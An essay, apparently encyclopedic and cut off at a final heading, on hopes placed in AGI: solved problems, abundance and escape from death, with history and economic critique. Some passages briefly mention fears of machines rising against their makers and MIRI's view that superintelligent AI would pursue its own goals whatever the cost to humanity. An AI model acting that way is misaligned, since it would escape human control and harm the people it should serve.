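# Why some people want artificial general intelligence: hopes of solved problems, abundance and escape from death

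## The hopes placed in advanced AI and where they came from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people can do. According to TIME, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, believes that if someone builds AGI, it will end all human disease, energy will be free and emit no carbon, ecosystems will start to recover, and nations will stop fighting over scarce resources. Sam Altman, who runs the rival company OpenAI, described a similar future in a blog post quoted by PC Gamer. In it, people "cure all diseases", spend more time with their families and fully realise their creative potential.

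Some people hope that advanced AI will solve problems that have defeated humans. They also hope for abundance, meaning goods and services so cheap that nobody lacks what they need and few need to work. Many enthusiasts hope to escape ageing and death as well. These hopes motivate some of the people who build or fund advanced AI, and a larger group who only follow the news about it share them. Critics reply that the promises go beyond the evidence, or that they restate old religious promises in technical language.

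### What the terms mean

The word "roughly" in the definition of AGI leaves room for disagreement about what a system must be able to do. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Hassabis requires a system to have every cognitive ability of the human mind, according to a Chinese news report, 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). A machine could meet OpenAI's definition but not Hassabis's, so two people may agree on what it can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

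Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. Meta's AI chief described it in similar terms in November 2026, as systems that surpass top humans in science, problem-solving and technology (The Express Tribune, *Meta AI chief says superintelligence is coming*, 2026). The usual account of how AGI would lead to superintelligence is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI does the research that produces a better AI, which then does the same.

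The singularity is a predicted point at which self-improving machine intelligence changes the world faster than people can follow. Sanders (2026) notes in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* that it has no agreed measurable threshold and no set date. This makes forecasts of it hard to refute, since nobody has said what would count as the singularity failing to happen.

Unlike the other three, transhumanism is a view about what people ought to do. Transhumanists think people should use technology to overcome biological limits, including ageing and death. AI is only one possible tool for that, and a transhumanist could put more faith in gene therapy.

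### Four hopes, each with its fear

The fullest attempt to classify what people want from intelligent machines is *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, by the University of Cambridge researchers Cave and Dihal (2019). They surveyed 300 works of fiction and nonfiction and sorted what they found into four pairs of hopes and fears.

| Hope | What people want from the machine | Paired fear | What they dread |
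|---|---|---|---|
| Immortality | A much longer and healthier life | Inhumanity | Losing one's identity, becoming more machine than human |
| Ease | A life free of work | Obsolescence | Becoming redundant |
| Gratification | Pleasure and company, up to a perfect friend | Alienation | People preferring machines to one another |
| Dominance | Power over others, for instance through smarter weapons | Uprising | The machines turning on their makers |

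*Scary Robots*, by Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, uses "immortality" broadly, to cover ordinary drug discovery and personalised medicine as well as living forever. The paper also connects the hopes to one another. A person who lives long and doesn't need to work has time for whatever gives pleasure, and wants the means to defend that life against others.

In Cave and Dihal's account, whether people get the hoped-for or the feared half of a pair depends on whether they can control the machine. A machine that could be the perfect servant, soldier or oracle would need intellect and agency, and a machine with a mind of its own may refuse. *The automaton chronicles* (Cave and Dihal, 2018) says people want something "superhuman in capacity, but subhuman in status", two requirements that conflict. The mathematician Norbert Wiener had already written in 1960 that people expect both intelligence and subservience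 from a slave, but that a cleverer slave is less willing to do things his master's way (quoted in Harris, 2022, *The History of AI Rights Research*).

That reasoning fits dominance and uprising best. For the other pairs, control has to mean more than obedience. Software that does the same work and always obeys can appear in a happy story about ease or a bitter one about obsolescence. The difference is whether the people whose work it does had a say in the change and still have enough to live on afterwards. Similarly, replacing an organ may feel like a gain to someone who chose it and like a loss of self to someone who had no choice.

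There is some evidence that perceived control affects how people judge AI. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, which reports on four workshops of researchers, writers and policymakers in 2017 and 2018, identifies it as a core theme in whether people view the technology well or badly. An analysis of more than 100,000 film subtitles, presented at one of the workshops, found that control or its loss was a recurring motif in films about AI. In a UK survey, Cave and colleagues presented the hope of gratification in purely pleasant terms, as an AI that "might become the perfect friend", but 30% of respondents reported concern and only 11% excitement. Respondents seem to have thought of the paired fear without being prompted.

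This evidence is about stories and people's reactions to them. Whether intelligence and obedience conflict in a real machine is a technical question, and a very capable system might have no wishes of its own that could conflict with its owner's. The 300 works also don't represent the whole world, since Cave and Dihal drew their classification from English-language Western narratives.

People's hopes for AGI fit the classification unevenly. Escape from death corresponds to immortality. Abundance covers both ease and gratification, because machines would do the work and people would enjoy the goods and the free time. Hassabis told Fortune (2026) to expect "radical abundance" and a "new golden era of discovery" within 10 to 15 years, a promise that doesn't fit in any single row of the table. Dominance rarely appears in lists of these hopes, although it is easy to imagine a government wanting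 AGI mainly for that purpose.

Problem-solving has no row because people mostly want it for the sake of something else. They want a cure in order to live, and a new energy source for cheap power. It still deserves separate treatment because the other hopes depend on it. In a 2014 passage that the Royal Society quotes, the physicist Stephen Hawking and three fellow scientists argued that everything civilisation offers is a product of human intelligence, so nobody can predict what people might achieve once AI magnifies it. They added that ending war, disease and poverty would be high on anyone's list. A few people also see solving problems as an end in itself, out of a curiosity that fits none of the four categories. Hassabis says that one of the first things he would do with an AGI is sit down with it and some great human scientists to work out the next level of physics, as 澎湃新闻 reports.

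### From Russian cosmism to the AI companies

Some of these wishes are far older than computers. In Homer's *Iliad*, the smith-god Hephaestus has golden handmaidens with understanding in their hearts, and in Greek legend he also made Talos, a bronze giant who guards the shores of Crete. According to medieval rumour, the scholar Roger Bacon had a bronze head that could answer any question. Cave and Dihal retell all three stories, in which the creations act as servants, soldier and oracle. Modern writers added the ideas that technology might abolish death for everyone and that a machine might improve itself.

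The hope of escaping death took an early and extreme form in Russia. Nikolai Fyodorov, a Moscow librarian who died in 1903, taught that humanity's one common task was to defeat death by scientific means and then bring back to life everyone who had ever lived. Historians call Fyodorov and those who shared his outlook the Russian cosmists, because they expected this enlarged humanity to spread into space. One of them, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, worked out much of the early theory of rocket flight.

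In Britain, the crystallographer J. D. Bernal described a mechanical means to a similar end. In *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929), he imagined people replacing their bodies with mechanical ones until only the brain remained, then linking their brains into a compound mind that could outlast any of its members.

Neither man relied on a thinking machine. That idea came from I. J. Good, a British statistician who had broken codes with Alan Turing during the war. In a 1965 paper, Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can, that machine could design one better still, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first such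 machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. His conclusion already contains the whole modern hope of solving everything with AI, as well as the condition that Cave and Dihal found in their stories half a century later. Good also assumed, without showing it, that each machine could improve on the last by enough to keep the process going.

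Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, linked computers to the wish to escape death. His book *Mind Children* (1988) describes a robot surgeon that scans a patient's brain layer by layer and replaces each layer with a computer simulation, until the whole mind runs on the computer. This is mind uploading, the hypothetical copying or transfer of a person's mind into a computer. Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT, asked whether people should "roboticize ourselves and stop dying". Labowe-Stoll, in *The Deep Spiritual History of AI*, quotes this line as proof that the whole field grew from a wish for salvation. The line shows that one of AI's founders had the wish, but it is weak evidence that the many researchers who wanted to build a better chess program or translate Russian shared it.

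Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, popularized the idea of the singularity. He predicted in 1993 that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and added, "Shortly after, the human era will be ended." Vinge contributed the idea of a horizon, a point beyond which the leading minds are no longer human and existing ways of predicting the future stop working. The thirty years ended in 2023, and it is still unclear whether he was wrong or only early.

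Around 1990, a group in California who called themselves Extropians built a movement around these ideas, with a magazine, an institute and an email list. Their leading thinker, the philosopher Max More, presented it as a philosophy of life in which people use reason and technology to push back every limit on them, including death. Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later did as much as anyone to spread the fear of superintelligence, both argued on the Extropians' email list when they were young.

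The inventor Ray Kurzweil then put dates on these hopes. He argued that computing power follows a smooth exponential curve that can be used to predict future events. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicted human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity in 2045, and he used the same method to forecast the defeat of ageing. According to a summary by the Social Science Research Council, Moravec and Kurzweil both promised that technology would extend the life of the body and free the mind from it. The scholar of religion Robert Geraci has compared their books to Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) traces the swings in opinion about AI through slogans, from "AI is impossible" (the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus in 1972) to "AI will solve all problems" (Kurzweil in 1999) and then "AI may kill us all" (Bostrom in 2014).

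Two companies then adopted this hope as their goal. Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, and they met an early investor, Peter Thiel, through the Singularity Summit, a conference that Kurzweil and Thiel had helped to start. According to 澎湃新闻, Hassabis still describes DeepMind's plan in two steps: solve intelligence, then solve everything else. This is a short version of Good's argument. Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI as a non-profit in December 2015, partly because they worried that Google, which had bought DeepMind the year before, would control the technology alone. Their stated aim was to advance digital intelligence in the way most likely to benefit humanity. TechRadar's *'Entirely automating everything is not the future we want'* reports that in 2026 OpenAI repeated its commitment to AGI that benefits everyone.

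### Wanting AGI, expecting it and trusting it

People who talk about these hopes often confuse three attitudes. The first is wanting AGI, which is a judgement that the world would be better with it. The second is expecting it soon, which is a forecast about technology. The third is trusting that it will go well, which is a forecast about what will happen once it exists. An argument for one is not an argument for the others. For example, rapid progress in AI does not show that AGI would be desirable, and the value of curing cancer does not make a cure more likely to arrive soon.

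Altman wants AGI and expects it soon, but his trust in it is conditional. In a podcast of December 2026 he said humanity was "on the eve of the singularity" and talked of nanobots and a space elevator, Sanders reports. He also called himself a "natural-born tech accelerationist", meaning someone who wants development to go faster, usually because they think delay forfeits large benefits. But he went on to say that his confidence in starting full recursive self-improvement without anything going wrong for people was "not super-high", and that governments would have to limit how far machine intelligence may exceed human intelligence. A week earlier, he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had asked AI laboratories to agree on such limits, with safeguards before each step up, according to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Altman's position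 is coherent, but his interviews are imperfect evidence of what he believes because he has commercial reasons both to promise much and to look careful.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California is the clearest case of expectation without the other two. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) reports that MIRI's researchers expect machines to surpass people and then pursue their own goals, whatever the consequences for humanity, and therefore want governments to halt development or regulate it strictly. Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000, as the Singularity Institute, to bring superintelligence about sooner. He later stopped trusting superintelligence but still expected it, and he eventually began campaigning against building it.

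Hassabis told TIME in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* that he had worked on AGI his entire life because he believed it would be the most beneficial technology ever invented, "if it's done properly and responsibly". During 2026 he shortened his forecast for its arrival from 3–5 years to 2–3, as 澎湃新闻 notes, but the reason he gives for wanting it did not change.

Someone who holds the republican view in political philosophy could believe every promise about a benevolent superintelligence and still reject it. On that view, freedom means having no master, so a person who lives well only because a master is kind is not free.

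## The hope that enough intelligence can solve any problem

Hassabis's plan for DeepMind, to solve intelligence and then everything else, is short for an argument with three premises:

1. The great problems, such as cancer, clean energy and poverty, remain unsolved mainly because the world is short of intelligence.
2. AI will supply intelligence cheaply and in enormous quantity.
3. The obstacles that remain will yield to that intelligence.

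The conclusion needs all three. Someone who expects AI to be brilliant and cheap can still doubt that brilliance is what poor countries lack.

Hassabis looks for what he calls "root node" problems, whose solution opens up whole branches of research. His main example is AlphaFold, a DeepMind system that predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from the sequence of its building blocks. Experimenters had worked out roughly 200,000 such shapes in half a century. In 2022 DeepMind released predictions for more than 200 million, and two years later Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

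Hassabis has said in lectures that the problems suited to this approach have a vast number of possible solutions, a clear measure of success, and either plenty of data or a good simulator. Protein folding and the board game Go fit that description. Ending poverty doesn't, since people disagree about what would count as success and nobody has a reliable simulator of a society. AlphaFold is therefore strong evidence that AI can solve problems like protein folding, but much weaker evidence that it can solve "everything else".

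### Amodei's compressed century

Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) makes the most detailed case for this hope by someone building the technology. Amodei runs the AI company Anthropic and used to work in biology and neuroscience. He dislikes the term AGI and writes instead about "powerful AI", which he defines as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It could do anything a person can do through a computer, including directing laboratory equipment, and could work alone on a task for weeks. Millions of copies would run at once, each at 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and uses the same definition in *The Adolescence of Technology*, his later essay on the dangers.

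His main prediction is that such a system would deliver the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years. He reasons that a few discoveries drive most of the field. By his count, about one major tool or technique arrives each year, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, and together they account for more than half of all progress. He thinks that many more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast. The same few people tend to make them repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters. Many could also have come sooner. Biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that they could edit genes with it. Successful projects often begin as low-budget side projects, so money can't be the main requirement. And because most of the discoveries are independent of one another, many AI scientists could pursue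 them in parallel.

This evidence has other explanations. A scientist who makes one great discovery attracts better students and equipment, which makes a second more likely regardless of talent. Missed opportunities are also easier to see in hindsight. A biologist in 1990 could have investigated many bacterial oddities but couldn't know which would matter. Amodei could answer that a million tireless AI researchers could investigate them all.

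If he is right, the compressed century would bring reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infectious disease. It could cut cancer cases and deaths by 95% or more, prevent Alzheimer's, cure most mental illness and double the human lifespan to about 150. He is less confident that AI can solve less technical problems, such as making poor countries rich, and he sees no strong reason to believe that it will favour democracy and peace.

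An air force with plenty of pilots but too few planes gains little from more pilots. Amodei applies this idea from economics to intelligence, and asks how much a task gains from more intelligence when something else is scarce. He names five things that limit the gain.

| Limit | Amodei's example | What more intelligence might do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals grow at their own pace | Find ways to learn from cells in a dish what now takes live animals |
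| Need for data | Physicists have many theories and too little accelerator data to choose between them | Speed up the building of a bigger accelerator |
| Intrinsic complexity | Chaotic systems, such as three bodies orbiting one another | Predict only slightly further ahead |
| Constraints from humans | Laws on clinical trials, habits, the behaviour of governments | Improve the trial system, or help create places with less bureaucracy |
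| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light | Nothing |

Amodei expects these limits to greatly restrict what AI can do at first, but he thinks it will gradually find ways around most of them, though never all. He therefore rejects both the idea of a singularity that transforms the world in days and the idea that better-than-human intelligence would add very little.

### The part of the work that isn't thinking

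In 2008, Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, used the word "thinkism" for the belief, which he considered mistaken, that only a lack of thinking power holds progress back. He argued that nobody can discover how a cell ages just by reasoning about it, because somebody has to grow the cells and wait. Kelly (2017) listed five assumptions behind the expectation of superhuman AI that he believed no evidence supported, including the assumption that a superintelligence could solve most of our problems.

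Suppose, for example, that developing a new drug takes 2 years of thinking and 8 years of trials. An AI that thinks 100 times faster would cut the thinking to about a week and the total from 10 years to 8.02. Infinitely fast thinking would save only another week. Halving the length of the trials as well would bring the total down to 4.02 years, saving about twice as much time as the hundredfold speedup in thinking. By contrast, if a 10-year problem consisted entirely of thinking, the same AI would solve it in about five weeks.

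Computer engineers call this general rule Amdahl's law. If thinking takes a share *p* of the total time and becomes *s* times faster, the whole job becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. If thinking takes 20% of the time, the job can't become more than 1.25 times faster, however fast the thinking gets.

Amodei's compressed century requires progress about ten times faster than today's. In the drug example, the whole process would have to take one year, leaving 0.98 years for trials that used to take 8. He accepts this and argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. The average cancer drug adds a few months of life, so researchers need huge studies to distinguish its effect from chance. As a rule of thumb, a drug with four times the effect needs about a sixteenth of the patients. The mRNA vaccines against COVID worked so well that regulators approved them in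 nine months, and Amodei thinks other drugs could take about a year from start to finish.

But COVID was an unusually favourable case. The virus was spreading so fast that trial volunteers caught it within weeks, and governments had paid for factories before the results came in. Alzheimer's develops over many years, so it would take a long time to prove that even a perfect preventive drug works, unless researchers find an early sign in the body that reliably predicts the disease. Amodei concedes that drugs against ageing face a similar difficulty.

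His stronger reply is that a country of geniuses could develop hundreds of drugs side by side, although Amdahl's law limits how soon any one of them arrives. They might all arrive together after eight years. That would still be a transformation, though not a quick one for a patient who is ill now. Each trial would also need its own patients, doctors and money.

Some readers think Amodei concedes too much. A response on the forum LessWrong, *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, objects that he imagines AI as a large number of very fast top scientists and gives no argument that progress will stop at that level. A radically smarter system might learn more from each experiment and need fewer of them. Amodei answers in a footnote that AI will go on improving itself but that the other limits will increasingly reduce the effect. The disagreement is about how much evidence the best possible thinker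 would need to predict what a molecule does in a human body. Nobody knows, and the drug example doesn't settle the question, because it assumes that trials take the same time however clever the designers are.

### Getting solutions into use

Even a tested solution helps nobody until people use it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists behind the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, base their account of AI on this point. They expect AI, like electricity, to have profound effects, but think these will arrive slowly however fast the technology improves. In slides also called *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan separates four stages: a new method, such as the large language model; a product that uses it, such as a code editor; early adoption by individuals; and adaptation, when organisations and laws change to suit it. Each stage has its own speed limit. American air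 traffic controllers still use technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although everyone can see the problems this delay causes.

The history of smallpox supports them. Edward Jenner tested a vaccine in 1796, and the last natural case occurred in 1977. For most of the time between, the world had an effective vaccine but lacked the organisation to deliver it. But ingenuity also helped eradicate the disease by improving delivery, as Amodei would expect. Freeze-dried vaccine survived tropical heat, a new two-pronged needle used less vaccine per person, and health workers learned to vaccinate around each outbreak instead of trying to reach everyone. Amodei guesses that about half the health benefits of AI could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years.

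Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that greater intelligence would do much better than people at some tasks. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained teams at forecasting events such as elections, because they think good teams with simple tools already forecast nearly as well as the available data allow. The blogger Scott Alexander replied that there is no reason to expect evolution to have made humans the best possible forecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that human ability depends on tools as well as biology, and that those tools now include AI. Forecasting contests can test their prediction.

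*AI is not normal technology*, a critique on LessWrong, argues that Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion does not follow, because effects that begin gradually may not stay gradual. That is fair as a point of logic, but their case also rests on the causes of delay, such as laws and institutions, which will not disappear because a model improves. The harder challenge is an AI that improves itself until it can reorganise those institutions too. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor said that self-improvement would not lead to superintelligence, because the bottlenecks lie outside the AI. Narayanan left more room for being wrong in his July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, where he said that the framework holds unless and until some discontinuity occurs, and gave recursive self-improvement as an example.

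In a talk that New Savanna (2026) summarises, the economist Tyler Cowen expects AI to lift economic growth only from about 2% a year to about 2.5% because of human bottlenecks. At the higher rate, an economy would double in 28 years instead of 35, which is a large gain over a lifetime but far less than a century of progress in a decade.

### Conflicts are not puzzles

Unlike puzzles, conflicts between people who want different things may have no answer that everyone involved would welcome. When two countries both want the whole of a river, no discovery can give it to both. A landlord and a tenant arguing about the rent already understand the situation, but they don't share an aim. More intelligence may even make matters worse if each side uses it to argue, spy or fight more effectively. Amodei himself points out that human conflict is adversarial and that AI can help both the "good guys"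 and the "bad guys".

Intelligence could still help prevent some wars. The political scientist James Fearon pointed out in 1995 that war destroys things both sides value, so there is usually some settlement that both would prefer to fighting. He argued that rational leaders miss it mainly because they have reasons to bluff about their strength, or because they cannot trust each other to keep a deal. A clever mediator could propose settlements that nobody had thought of, and cheap monitoring could make promises easier to verify. Hassabis hopes that nations will stop fighting over scarce resources once technology makes those resources plentiful. That could work for water or energy, but not for a holy city or first place in a hierarchy of powers, because there is only one of each.

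The same difficulty can appear in problems that look technical. An engineer can design a cheap source of clean power, but the owners of coal mines will lose money if people adopt it, and they can use their votes and lawyers to oppose it. Technical progress makes it easier to compensate them by making the new source cheaper, but someone still has to decide to pay.

### Mathematics in 2026

Pure mathematics depends on thinking alone more than any other field does. A proof needs no patients, factories or permits, and a computer can check it. Mathematics was therefore where the hope was most likely to prove right, and in 2026 it did.

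On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with the company's AI, Claude. Bernhard Riemann had conjectured in 1859 that, apart from a known set of exceptions, the zeros of a certain function all lie on a single line. The position of these zeros determines how regularly the prime numbers are spread. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. By then, dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proved the exact statement experts had agreed on beforehand, and several separately written checkers had accepted the proof.

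Two months earlier OpenAI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions and is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) called the solution a milestone and noted that mathematicians and AI models had worked on it together. The amount of human help varies a lot. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Alpöge guided Claude through months of repeated attempts, whereas OpenAI obtained most of the 377 results it released in October from a single prompt.

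These results confirm that, in mathematics, AI can supply intelligence of the highest kind and that the problems had gone unsolved for lack of it. This progress has directly affected the Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers, who leads a group that tried to make computers prove interesting theorems by studying how humans do it. Language models have now learned to prove such theorems without the group's insights, which removes one of the main reasons for its work.

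The implications for other fields are less clear. Proving a result about fluid equations doesn't produce a quieter aircraft. Narayanan and Kapoor had said in advance that no breakthrough in capability should make anyone more sceptical of their view, because they think the delays occur in deployment. The Riemann proof is consistent with that view, but the speed of change in mathematics is harder to reconcile with it. Within months, AI had changed mathematics so much that leading mathematicians were talking of a threat to the profession. Not much slows adoption where a new user needs little more than a laptop.

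### Solving without understanding

In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, among the highest honours in mathematics, objected to the way AI companies use famous problems as benchmarks. In their declaration, published in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), they accept that AI can solve major problems but argue that "solving problems is only a tool and proxy" for the real goal, which is understanding. In the past, a solution to a famous problem was a sure sign that someone had found new ideas. Other mathematicians then discussed and simplified those ideas until students could learn them from a textbook, and some eventually became tools for everyone. The signatories fear that large numbers of AI-generated solutions will disrupt this process, and that students will lose the problems they used to train on.

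The Riemann proof came ten weeks later and closely matched the worry. Alpöge published no paper for humans to read because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Torres reports that the *Quanta* journalist Konstantin Kakaes expected mathematicians to accept such a proof before anyone understood it, and that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson thought distilling its ideas would take years.

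Other mathematicians disputed the premise about what their subject is for. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) describes a spectrum from mathematicians who solve problems in order to understand to those who seek understanding in order to solve problems, and he doesn't want to tell the second group that their temperament is wrong. Proofs and Prompts published two further replies in *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind pointed out that mathematicians already rely on theorems they have never fully understood, so verified machine proofs simply add to the results they can use. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agreed that understanding is the goal but found it strange to blame machines for producing results when universities have spent decades rewarding people for the same thing.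 He also questioned the assumption that AI will become extremely good at proving theorems without gaining the other abilities mathematicians value.

How much the objection weakens the larger hope depends on why someone wants an answer. A person who wants a cure can do without an explanation. Aspirin relieved patients' headaches for some seventy years before John Vane showed in 1971 how it works. The objection is more serious for Hassabis's wish to work out the next level of physics, because a theory that no physicist could follow would not satisfy that curiosity.

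### Medicine

Developing a drug takes both thinking and waiting. One of the most advanced tests of AI in this work so far is rentosertib, a drug for a fatal scarring of the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the protein that the drug acts on and to design the molecule. It settled on a candidate in about 18 months, and the first evidence that the drug might help patients came more than three years later. In a trial of 71 people, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, patients on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity over 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost 20. The result is encouraging, but only 18 people took that dose and a larger trial has to confirm it. As with the invented drug above, AI seems to have shortened the design but left the trials about as long as before.

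A 2024 industry-wide count by Jayatunga and colleagues found that 80% to 90% of AI-discovered drugs passed the first phase of human trials, which mainly tests safety, well above the historical average. About 40% passed the second phase, which tests whether a drug works. That was roughly the usual rate. AI seemed to be helping chemists design safer molecules, but not yet helping biologists pick better targets. However, only ten drugs had finished the second phase, and their designers used AI systems far weaker than those of 2026.

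The hope may depend more on that success rate than on the speed of any single trial. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail. If better thinking raised the success rate from one in ten to two in ten, the same patients, doctors and money would yield twice as many new medicines, even if every trial took as long as it does today.

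## The hope of abundance

People who expect AI to bring abundance usually make three claims: output will soar, the prices of necessities will collapse, and everyone will share in the result. The first does not guarantee the other two. Twice as many new medicines would make the world richer, but patients would still need a way to pay for them.

Each claim could be true without the next. An economy could multiply its output by building data centres, rockets and yachts while food and rent cost as much as before. Prices could fall by 90% without helping a driver whose wages had fallen to nothing. How much machines can produce depends mostly on engineering, but who gets the output depends on ownership, taxes and votes.

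### What Altman and Musk expect

Altman (2021) argued in *Moore's Law for Everything* that labour is the main cost at many steps in the supply chain. If robots did that work, building a house would cost little more than renting the robots, and the rent would fall too if other robots made them. Moore's law is the observation that computer chips became twice as powerful for the same price about every two years. Altman asked readers to imagine the prices of housing, education, food and clothing halving every two years for decades. At that rate, a weekly shop that used to cost $320 would cost $10 after ten years.

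He did not expect the benefits to spread automatically. Unless policy changes, he wrote, "most people will end up worse off than they are today", because power will shift from workers to the owners of capital. He therefore proposed a fund that would collect an annual tax of 2.5% on the value of large companies, paid in shares, and on the value of all privately held land, paid in cash. He valued American companies at $50 trillion and the land at $30 trillion, assumed that both would double within a decade, and subtracted 15% for the effect of the tax. Collecting 2.5% of the remaining $136 trillion and dividing it among 250 million adults would give each of them roughly the $13,500 a year that he promised. That was barely above the official poverty line for an American living alone when he wrote, though he expected falling prices to let it buy much more.

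Altman's June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* describes a feedback loop. People would make the first million humanoid robots by existing methods, and those robots would dig the minerals, drive the trucks and run the factories that produce more robots and data centres. Altman expects intelligence and energy to become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s. He thinks that with both, and good governance, people could in theory have anything else.

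OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) offers proposals, which the company describes as early and exploratory, for sharing the gains from AI. One is a public wealth fund, partly financed by AI companies, that would pay its returns directly to American citizens, and another is a four-day week without a pay cut (Fortune, 2026). In September 2026 Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the UN Security Council that the gains from science and growth should serve the people, and that no person, company or country should use AI to impose its world view on everyone else (summarised in Chinese in IT之家, *OpenAI CEO奥尔特曼联合国演讲*, 2026).

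Elon Musk promises more, and sooner. In April 2026 he called for a "universal HIGH INCOME", paid by cheque from the US government, as the best answer to unemployment caused by AI. eWeek's *Elon Musk Proposes ‘Universal High Income’ to Combat Rising AI Unemployment* reports that when people asked how everyone could afford a penthouse, he said anyone who wanted one could have one, because output would be several orders of magnitude higher than today's. At the White House in September he said that everyone in the world could have better medical care than anyone in the room, including himself (Hilotin, *Elon Musk*, 2026). By December he was predicting a "universal epic income" within 5 to 10 years, enough for anyone to go to the Moon or Mars (Gioino, *Meet Elon Musk's AI version of universal basic income*, 2026). He also guesses that money will eventually stop being relevant, as it has in Iain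 M. Banks's Culture novels (Fortune, 2025).

Musk says the cheques would not cause inflation because output would grow far faster than the supply of money. Reason's *Elon Musk's Mistaken Call for a 'Universal High Income'* (2026) agrees that AI will almost certainly push prices down. Widerquist, in *What Elon Musk Gets Right and Wrong About Universal Basic Income*, accepts that there might be no inflation but calls the prediction wishful thinking. Musk's reasoning works arithmetically for the average price. If spending doubles and output rises tenfold, the average price falls by 80%. But people would spend much of their extra money on things machines can't make more of, so rents could rise even if shirts became much cheaper.

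### Keynes's fifteen-hour week

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the British economist John Maynard Keynes told readers in the middle of a slump that their pessimism was mistaken. He predicted that by 2030 the standard of living in advancing countries would be four to eight times as high. He thought people would still want some work to feel content, but that three hours a day, or fifteen a week, would be enough.

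Keynes was roughly right about income. British output per head had reached 3.7 times its 1930 level by 2001. But he was wrong about the fifteen-hour week, since a full-time job in Britain still takes about 37 hours. Project Syndicate's *Labor’s Paradise Lost* points out that working hours stopped falling in the 1980s and that the well-off have taken most of the productivity gains since then. That helps to explain why a cleaner can't afford to work fifteen hours, but not why a highly paid lawyer works sixty.

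Keynes gave part of the answer himself when he distinguished absolute needs, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, from relative needs, which they feel only because satisfying them lifts them above their neighbours. He thought growth could satisfy the absolute needs but that the relative ones might be insatiable. The lawyer may be working to afford a better school or street than other lawyers can.

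Altman said in July 2026 that the promised four-hour working week had never come and that people would be busier in a world with superintelligence, according to 智东西's *奥尔特曼最新访谈* (2026). Musk expects work to become optional, so the two disagree about whether abundance would free people from work. Keynes's mistake is weaker evidence about AGI than it seems. People kept working long hours partly because employers kept paying them to, and an employer has less reason to pay for work that a machine does better and more cheaply.

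### Seafront homes

An economy that grows by 3% a year is 1.34 times as large after ten years. If it grows by 30% a year, it is 13.8 times as large. Suppose a town has 100 seafront homes, 1,000 families want one, and the cheapest costs $1 million. The hundred families who can pay most live in them. If every family's income were multiplied by 13.8, the same hundred families could still outbid the other nine hundred, so they would keep the homes, and the cheapest would cost about $13.8 million.

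Economists call such things positional goods, a term that Fred Hirsch introduced in the 1970s. Access to them depends on a person's position relative to other people, so growth that lifts everyone equally gives nobody a better chance. First prize in a competition and a place at the most prestigious university are other examples. Musk's penthouses are only partly positional. Robots could build every family a large flat with a terrace and a fine view, but only one family in each building can live above all the others.

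The nine hundred families still gain a great deal, since they can heat their homes, eat well and see an excellent doctor. Abundance requires only that everyone has what they need, which does not include a place on the seafront.

The difficulty is more serious when the thing in fixed supply is a necessity, such as land. Suppose that the incomes of people who own machines rise 13.8 times and everyone else's rise 1.34 times. The owners can then outbid their neighbours for ordinary homes too, and a family whose income has risen 34% may have to move away. Altman's example of the cheap robot-built house assumes that it stands "on land you already own". He wants to tax land, which would return some of its rising value to people who have none. Machines could also build taller housing, and people who no longer commute could live where land is cheap.

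### Owning the machines
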